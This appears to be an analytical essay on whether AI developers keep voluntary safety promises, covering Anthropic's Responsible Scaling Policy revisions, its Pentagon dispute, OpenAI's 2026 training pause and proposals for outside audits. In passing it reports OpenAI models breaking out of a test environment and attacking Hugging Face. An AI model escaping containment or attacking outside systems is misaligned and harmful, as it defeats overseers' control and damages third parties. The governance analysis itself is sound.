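Only one of these promises has a published text, and OpenAI worded it loosely, so they are weak evidence for a claim about "every single time". The pause commitments that companies weakened by 2026 are better evidence, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. There is also a risk of counting only the failures. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in 2025 when its policy required them, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, though Samin notes that it had narrowed one of the security requirements a week earlier.

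### A base rate from the chemical industry

Other industries have been making voluntary promises for longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to improve their safety and environmental practices. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with chemical companies that had not joined, using the figures for toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 that US factories had to report to the government. They adjusted for each factory's size, its line of business and the toxicity of its emissions.

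Members improved no faster than non-members, and King and Lenox's estimates suggested that members improved more slowly. Companies with worse pollution records were also more likely to join. The association had no explicit penalties for members that fell short, and King and Lenox concluded that an industry has great difficulty regulating itself without such penalties.

This is one programme, so it does not provide a base rate for broken promises. The chemical industry also had many little-known companies that could shelter behind a shared reputation, whereas journalists and rivals watch each leading AI developer closely. That should make AI companies' promises somewhat more reliable. But King and Lenox could check the members only because the law forced every factory to report its emissions. Researchers would have no comparable figures for, say, the share of computing power that AI developers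 devote to safety.

### Honest changes of mind

Samin argues that leaders at Anthropic have consistently changed their minds in favour of fewer restrictions, as one would expect if competition were driving them. Leaders of AI companies have learned a great deal since 2023, and some of their promises may have been mistakes. But if they were only learning, Samin argues, their changes of mind would go in both directions, like a random walk.

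Suppose a company changes its safety rules five times. If it is honestly learning, and each change is as likely to tighten the rules as to loosen them, the chance that all five loosen them is one in 32. If it always gives way to competition, all five will loosen them. Five loosenings would therefore favour competition over honest learning as the explanation by a likelihood ratio of 32. This holds only if the five changes are independent. If they all followed from one discovery, such as that governments were not going to slow AI down, honest learning would produce the same pattern about half the time, and the ratio would fall to about two.

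People at Anthropic point to a common cause of this kind. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said the company had misjudged how favourable the environment would be for policy and coordination. Thomas added that setting sensible thresholds years in advance had proved extremely hard. If the first rules were too strict because nobody had tried them, honest corrections would mostly loosen them. A critic compiling a list of changes to find broken promises is also unlikely to record when a company tightened something.

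Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected instead that "untrustworthy" is too coarse a verdict to be useful. Ngo, who disclosed that about two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, wanted Samin to say what standard Anthropic had failed to meet and how it compared with other AI companies, or with companies in general. Samin replied that a system can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole. Their readers also disagreed about some of the underlying facts. Samin maintained that Anthropic had tried to kill SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill that the governor eventually vetoed. An Anthropic employee answered that the company had tried to replace a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could.

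Ngo is right about the wording, for the reason O'Neill gave when she advised people to ask about particular claims and commitments. But the incentive argument is more specific than Samin's headline, since it concerns promises that would slow a company down relative to its competitors. Showing that a change of mind was honest does little to weaken that argument. Competition affects what leaders sincerely come to believe, and an employee who joined because of a pause commitment has lost it either way. Honesty matters more to how much we should blame the leaders than to whether their next promise of the same kind will last.

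### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The best evidence against the view comes from Anthropic, in the same month that it dropped its pause commitment. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

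In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Drawing on a later court opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept, and that Amodei refused on the 26th, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". Fortune (2026) reported that the government was by then threatening to cancel the contract and take other drastic steps, so Amodei knew refusing could be expensive.

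According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic could have given way and reasoned that it was conceding only wording. Amodei answered that the law permits more than people suppose. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

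On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Contractors could no longer count on using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the two supply chain risk designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The court permanently barred the government from enforcing that designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

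The judges in Washington were interpreting a broader law, under which a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports evidence of earlier friction: researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The judges did not dispute the California judge's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

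Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the surviving designation stays in force.

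Anthropic's conduct counts against the claim that companies always break their promises when keeping them would hurt the business. It had published limits on what customers could do with its model. When the most powerful customer in the world demanded that it drop two of them, Anthropic kept both and suffered for it. This surprised people who held the cynical view. A reader commenting on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee's account of a similar dispute, called Anthropic's stand "extremely surprising".

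A surprise like this should change minds. Suppose someone was 90% sure that Anthropic's promises almost always give way under pressure, and thought there was a 10% chance that they often hold. Suppose they also put the chance of a refusal at 10% in the first case and 60% in the second. After the refusal, they should be only 60% sure that the promises almost always give way.

It is less clear how far the episode applies to other promises. The contract was worth about a third of one per cent of the annual revenue Anthropic was reporting by July, although the designation also put other business at risk. The refusal may also have helped the company keep staff and customers who share its concerns. The incentive argument is mainly about promises that would make a company fall behind in the race, and the refusal did not slow Anthropic's work on more capable models.

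Anthropic was still willing to work with the military. In the same *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei took pride in Anthropic having been the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. He objected to fully autonomous weapons partly on technical grounds, writing that today's systems are "not reliable enough" to power them (also reported by Fortune, 2026). A more reliable model would weaken that objection. We can learn a lot from the episode about whether Anthropic will enforce a written restriction on how customers use Claude, but much less about whether it would stop training a dangerous model.

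Mowshowitz, who gave Anthropic credit for the refusal, has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later. A promise has to hold through changes in leadership, finances and competition, while an applicant or a regulator can already observe a present refusal and what the company loses by it.

### Other costly tests

Google faced much the same pressure from the Pentagon. The former employee who wrote *Why I left Google DeepMind* spent several months trying to get the company to keep its commitment against supporting killer robots, and concluded that "pressure won and pledges lost", though this is the verdict of one disappointed participant. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that enraged some of its employees, as Transformer reported in *Government control of AI has begun*. But if two companies in the same market responded differently to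 similar demands, the people in charge and the company's structure must matter as well as competition. Some readers of the former employee's account credited Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board.

OpenAI's actions in August 2026 are a more direct test of the argument because they involved slowing down. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own frontier safety policy. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, as Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training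 run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented this as a kept promise. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) quotes him as saying "We always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards before work on Astra could fully resume. The company also accepted a continuing expense, because its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. The timing was poor for a company trying to please its shareholders. Liu reports that OpenAI lost $12.3 billion on its operations in the second quarter and that some investors were disappointed by how slowly its revenue was growing compared with Anthropic's.

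OpenAI might have halted even if it had never promised to. A company whose models have just attacked another business has strong legal and commercial reasons to stop and repair its systems. Two weeks is also a short time, and Altman still expected to release new models soon. The British government's testers had already examined GPT-6 Astra by September, so OpenAI cannot have delayed that model for long.

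Some of the commenters Liu quotes suspected that OpenAI's training slowdown was a bid for publicity or an excuse for a training run that was going badly, and an outsider would struggle to tell either motive from caution. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team that checks its models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

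The hold on the largest run is better evidence than the two-week pause, because OpenAI could not know when it would be able to lift the hold. But it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's refusal, because OpenAI had more reasons of its own to impose it.

### What would count against the view

Yudkowsky asks people who keep score to count only outcomes, and not to credit a company for a promise before it has fallen due. This rule is sensible, but scorekeepers also have to list the hard promises that companies kept, and decide which promises count as hard before finding out what happened. Otherwise a defender of the view can always say afterwards that a kept promise must have been easy to keep. By any reasonable standard fixed in advance, Anthropic's refusal belongs on the list, so "every single time" is no longer true. A weaker claim, that promises to slow down usually give way when competitors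 don't slow down too, has held up so far.

Mowshowitz has committed to saying publicly that he was wrong about that claim if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and loses something important as a result. The same test would work for any developer. It would be most convincing if the company had no recent accident to clean up, a competitor released a better model during the pause, and the company had written down beforehand what would trigger and end the pause. OpenAI could also provide a smaller piece of evidence by publishing figures by July 2027 showing that it had spent the promised 20% on the problem.

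## The case for revising commitments openly, and whether that breaks them

Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), disagrees with people who expect competition to erode promises and count each weakened promise as a failure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that the first version of most things is bad, and that outsiders should ask whether a change improves the policy rather than presume that any loosening is dishonourable. On this view, a company that announces a change, explains it and keeps disclosing its risks can deserve trust even if it now promises less. Anthropic's pause commitment is a good test of the view, because the old and new versions are public and people on both sides have explained their reasoning at length.

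### How the pause commitment worked

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level of risk. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to provide the safeguards.

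This was an if-then commitment. If a model had a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards or pause. The tests had to give early warning, so Anthropic promised to repeat them every three months, or whenever a model's effective compute (a combined measure of computing power and efficiency) had grown fourfold. It also aimed for a sixfold margin between the models it had tested and the level at which they would become dangerous.

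By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to be released if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and Anthropic had added the stronger safeguards and checked that it needed no further safeguards.

Anthropic had never promised to pause under all circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, compares the escape clauses in different versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent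 safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

METR recommended a clause of this kind in 2023, on the condition that a company using it would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. But Anthropic had also reserved the right to amend the whole policy, and in February 2026 it did that instead of using the clause.

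### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 centers on a table with two columns of safeguards, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps in its July amendment, version 3.4. One column lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do. The other lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

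The columns differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use it, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own, less demanding plan is to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected Level 4 security of itself. Anthropic did keep its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever others did.

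Anthropic also now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades its own progress. It describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower them simply because it can't reach them. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of them by launching several "moonshot" security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Neither is much of a test, because a company can launch a project without achieving anything. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which should be harder to meet.

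The other new document is the risk report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it must assess the overall risk and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. It also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

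Outside review of these reports is compulsory only if one of the models has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge whether to agree with it. The reviewer then receives an almost complete version, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Karnofsky would have preferred an earlier trigger, but he explains that hardly anyone has experience of such reviews, and that a careless reviewer could do the company harm it would struggle to answer without revealing secrets. He also admits that the threshold is where it is partly because Anthropic ran out of time to refine it.

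Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead.

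Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1 it made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4 Anthropic promised to disclose publicly when it cuts material from a risk report, but it also narrowed its promise to share the complete report, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. These amendments both tightened and loosened the policy, whereas Samin had argued that Anthropic's changes of mind consistently favour fewer restrictions. However, none of the stricter changes obliges Anthropic to slow down.

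The threshold for automating AI research may matter more than any of this, since both pause conditions and the compulsory review depend on it. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective scale by nine in a year, so a doubled pace would multiply it by 81, as much as two normal years would.

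The July revision also specified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing progress by as much, leaving the overall pace level. Anthropic's reason is plausible: the threshold should capture runaway acceleration. But a developer that can redefine a trigger can postpone a commitment without changing the commitment's wording, so anyone tracking the policy should follow its definitions as closely as its commitments.

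### Why Anthropic's staff defend the change

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its new model posed little risk of helping someone build a weapon. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", unable to show either that their models are safe or that they are dangerous.

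Karnofsky also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. If the company declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to protect the weights against state-backed thieves, which he thinks would have required a pause, possibly for years. Leaders at the company thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but he would rather write risk reports without that pressure.

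The remaining argument is that a company that paused alone would achieve little. Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Karnofsky expects that in today's politics a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible person to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has privately written some down, but doubts that anyone could define them well enough to make a binding promise.

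Drake Thomas felt something like grief for the spirit of the first RSP, but he considers the new one a substantial improvement. He thinks crisp thresholds led staff to work on the wrong things, and that the old policy encouraged people to ask whether Anthropic was complying with its commitments rather than whether the commitments did any good.

aysja, a pseudonymous commenter on Karnofsky's post, turned the argument about pressure around. If the prospect of a costly pause tempted Anthropic to understate its risks, that was a reason to doubt whether it could govern itself at all. Removing the pause takes away one motive for calling a dangerous model safe, but it also leaves the company free to release the model. Karnofsky answered that he meant ordinary psychological pressure, of the kind that makes people reluctant to admit mistakes, and that nobody in management had imposed it. That is a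 fair correction. However, the commercial motive for playing down a risk remains, and a reader of the new risk reports should allow for it.

Karnofsky credits the old policy with the classifiers that block attempts to extract weapons advice from Claude, which required cooperation from many parts of the company. He thinks staff worked on them mainly because everyone knew the goal was public and had leadership's support, and so he thinks the roadmap could motivate people just as well. He may be right, but the classifiers are weak evidence of that, because Anthropic built them while the threat of a pause was still in force. Mowshowitz doubts that missing an aspirational goal would embarrass the company enough to have the same effect.

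Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to favour it on balance. They consider three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise that nobody will carry out. But they also list promises that Anthropic could have made unconditionally with little sacrifice, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. Fear of falling behind competitors explains why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, but not why it omitted these promises.

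Anthropic and Karnofsky also give different reasons for the change. In the policy, Anthropic attributes it to a collective action problem, in which one developer's restraint achieves little unless others show it too. Karnofsky does not regard the race as a coordination problem, and says he was mainly correcting design flaws. He believes both accounts are honest. However, they lead to different predictions, because Anthropic should restore the commitment once its competitors make an equivalent one if it dropped the commitment for lack of one, but restoring it would be a mistake if it was badly designed. Someone deciding how far to rely on the new policy would want to know which explanation the board accepted.

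### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Few of the critics think Anthropic should have paused just because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it. He also thinks people should answer for the promises they break, and he objects to what Anthropic had led others to expect.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not give in to the Sirens. He had been asking them about the supposed promise not to push the frontier, and he says they replied that the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He says some also told him that the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. When he objected that no company could protect its models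 from such hackers without drastic measures, they told him to defer to Anthropic's security experts.

A critic complained that Anthropic's RSP did not make clear when the company would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the critic obviously hadn't read it, quoted the pause commitment and called such criticisms "exceedingly lazy takes".

After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said that Habryka had misunderstood this reply. Hubinger said he had been answering the claim that the text was unclear, that the text was very clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate matter. He added that he had always said the policies would work mainly by turning into regulation, which now looked very unlikely, so people should expect less of them.

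Habryka answered with an analogy in which a website assures a worried user that it is committed to never sharing private messages. A week later, it invokes a clause that lets it change its privacy policy, and shares all the messages. The user would not be satisfied to hear that the assurance had only described the policy at the time.

Hubinger has a point about the literal wording of the exchange, and Thomas agrees with him that Habryka's quotation is a poor example. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would pause, which is a question about conduct. Hubinger and Habryka also set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka points out that its terms made no exception for a change of policy. Mowshowitz recalls that Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance of a pause. It seems likely that Hubinger sincerely regarded the text as a guide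 to what the company would do, and that his listeners did too.

aysja claimed that many people had relied on the pause commitment, including when they chose careers. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this, but said he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, or who made plans because of it. Nobody in the discussion produced a list. The best support for the claim comes from Thomas, who was answering questions from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety, though a smaller one than the talk about the frontier.

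Thomas went further than any of his colleagues. He wrote that much of the first RSP, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and included himself among those who had acted badly. He did not accept that there had been a secret plan. He explained that no version of the policy clearly defined a commitment or the consequences of breaking one, so employees had relied on their own assumptions.

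Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another Anthropic employee, denies that there was any breach, because he regards updating a policy as completely different from violating it. He would count misleading the public in a risk report as a violation, but not replacing the policy through its own amendment procedure. A critic replied that most readers had taken the commitment to mean that Anthropic would not do something, not that it would announce a change of mind before doing it. If Anthropic knew this and let them go on believing it, it misled the public, which Hatfield-Dodds himself would object to.

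His distinction is sound as far as it goes. Outsiders can rely on a company that follows its amendment procedure not to change course in secret. But they may get very little warning, because Anthropic's current rules allow it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. According to Thomas, early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, 13 months before the public saw it. In that time Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2, with the pause commitment still in them. Someone who joined the company in the summer of 2025 because of that commitment was relying on a promise that employees were already discussing how to replace. A company that wanted credit for revising openly could announce when a major commitment is under review and promise a few months' notice before changing it.

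### Sorting the outcomes

Much of the argument is about whether to call the change a broken promise. Six outcomes describe the cases better than "kept" and "broken", which leave out most of what the two sides disagree about. The sorting depends on when a commitment binds, which is once its condition has been met, or is so close to being met that the company already has to choose between doing what it promised and going ahead without doing so.

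| Outcome | What a checker has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The condition arose and the company did what it had promised | Anthropic added ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 when it could no longer rule out the risk |
| Kept only in letter | The company satisfied the wording but not the purpose that people relied on | Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but not jailbreaks |
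| Revised before it bound | The company changed the promise publicly while the condition was still some way off | Anthropic dropped the written pause commitment in February 2026 |
| Revised when it bound | The company changed the promise when it was about to have to act on it | Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 |
| Broken | The condition arose, the promise still stood and the company did not keep it | Mistral promised in 2024 to publish a safety policy and had not done so by mid-2026 |
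| Impossible to check | The wording, the date or the evidence is missing | Google promised DeepMind an ethics board in an agreement that it has not published |

The narrowed security standard shows why timing matters. Before May 2025, Anthropic excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the standard. On 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders, and about a week later it announced that it had met the standard. It argued that terrorists were more likely to get weapons advice by jailbreaking a model than by stealing one, and that very few employees could steal one anyway. That could well be true. But Karnofsky has since written that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available, so the change also relieved Anthropic of a requirement it was about to miss.

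Other revisions are harder to distinguish from broken promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It withdrew this promise on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels. Less than two months later it released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. If that model was already in development in March, Anthropic withdrew the promise at a time when it required the next level's tests to be defined.

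The categories also don't measure importance. In its 2024 review of the first year of the RSP, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. Strictly, it broke both promises. It then extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Few people would trust a company less for finishing tests three days late, and the disclosure counts in its favour.

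The written pause commitment only just counts as "revised before it bound". According to Anthropic's own assessments, no model had reached a threshold that called for a pause. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its latest model could do the work of a junior researcher. Passing that threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. By Karnofsky's account, the people who made the assessments were also under pressure to find that their models fell short of the thresholds.

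Employees made a different promise to Habryka and others, that Anthropic would not use its power of amendment to escape a costly pause. If those employees were entitled to speak for the company, Anthropic broke that promise on 24 February 2026, whatever its amendment procedure allowed. Hatfield-Dodds is judging the written promise and Habryka the spoken one, so both can be right. A job applicant who heard the spoken promise in an interview has good reason to feel let down. A regulator who relied only on the text has less to complain about, but has learned that a clause offers little assurance if the company can amend it on the same day.

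Revising a promise openly is some evidence of honesty. Anthropic attracted bad headlines that it could have avoided, at least for a while, by keeping the old text and quietly reading it loosely. A company that cared only about its reputation would have been more tempted to do that. However, the revision gives little reason to trust Anthropic's future promises to slow down. A company that always revises its promises shortly before they would bind it is no more constrained than one that always breaks them. Mowshowitz and Habryka would therefore like Anthropic's staff to stop using the word "commitment" and say what the company intends to do. After the change, Kaplan still said that Anthropic was "committed to doing as well or better" if all its competitors were transparently acting responsibly.

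### Pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic has received most of the criticism, partly because its staff have argued about the change in public. But the Future of Life Institute found the same retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and said that some of the four companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent in return.

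The institute's summary does not include each company's old and new wording, or how close any company was to having to pause. It is therefore enough to establish a pattern, but not to place each change in the table. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so the reviewers may be quicker than others to call a change a retreat. Someone could settle the question for each change by finding the two versions, the date of the change and the company's latest test results at that date.

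Some of this information is available for Meta. Its promise to "stop development" was still in force when METR compared the policies in December 2025, and its newer framework came out before the index's cut-off in June 2026. If that promise is the one Meta weakened, it did so in those six months. To decide whether the promise was binding by then, an outsider would need to know whether Meta had a model near the threshold.

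OpenAI's promise still had some force after the company weakened it. The training halt in August 2026 counts as keeping what remained of the promise, though OpenAI may have had other motives for halting. The halt doesn't show that weakening the promise was harmless, because a stricter rule might have required a longer halt.

The institute urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and adds that it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. A promise to pause is hard to check if nobody outside the company knows who would have to order the pause. Until someone compares the dated versions of their commitments, the fairest entry for Google DeepMind and Meta is "revised, timing unknown".

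### Promises to slow down together

As the companies weakened their promises to pause alone, they became more willing to talk about pausing together. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed, within days of each other, having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced models. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these statements come with heavy conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on identical terms that others could verify. No company committed to going first, and nobody defined what would start or end the pause or who would decide.

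A company that promises to pause only if its competitors agree to pause too can continue without breaking its promise until they agree. If four companies each make this promise about the other three, they all keep it whether they pause together or never pause. Endorsing a joint pause also requires nothing of a company as long as no joint pause is on offer. But the endorsements make it harder for these companies to argue later that a pause would be wrong in principle.

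The promises would be easier to test if somebody drafted an actual agreement. It would name the parties, the event that triggers the pause, the method of checking that everyone has stopped and the conditions for starting again. Like many treaties, it would take effect only when every party named in it had signed. A company that meant its promise could sign early without falling behind, because it would not have to stop until the others did, while a company that hoped it would never have to pause would have a reason to delay.

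With such a text, the same six outcomes would apply. A company would keep its promise by signing and then stopping training when the trigger came. It would keep only the letter of the promise if it insisted on terms it knew Chinese companies could not accept. It would break the promise by refusing an agreement that met all its published conditions, or by signing and continuing to train in secret. For now the promises are impossible to check, but any of the three companies could begin to change that by publishing the trigger, end point and judge it would accept.

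## The case for outside checks in place of trust

Drivers rarely wonder whether a petrol station's owner is honest, because inspectors test the pumps and fine owners whose pumps dispense less than they charge for. Some people would like to treat AI developers the same way. If outsiders can check a developer's claims and punish false ones, the developer's character and the sincerity of its promises matter much less.

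*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, is an early and influential statement of this view. They thought published ethical principles were not enough and asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. An example is "an outside team attacks every model for two weeks before release", whereas "we take safety seriously" is too vague to test. Their recommendations included third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and a shared record of incidents. They also hoped that checks would ease competitive pressure, since a developer that can confirm its rivals are being careful has less reason to neglect safety itself.

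*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest comes from a time-limited audit, and the highest from continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

The largest developers now say they want something similar. In September 2026 Amodei called for external evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what editorial independence meant.

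### What evaluators need

An evaluator with access only to a released model can prove that the model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. Failing to find the ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the evaluator may not have tried the right approach. Such tests also cannot show what the company's unreleased models can do, or whether its staff follow its published safety procedures.

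Documents cover more topics, but the company writes them. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR considered poor evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A review like this can show that an argument is weak, but the conclusion may still be true.

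Interviews can fill some of the gaps if staff feel free to talk and the evaluator can use what they say. Apollo Research, one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to contradict its documents.

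Evaluators also sometimes have to take a developer's word. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

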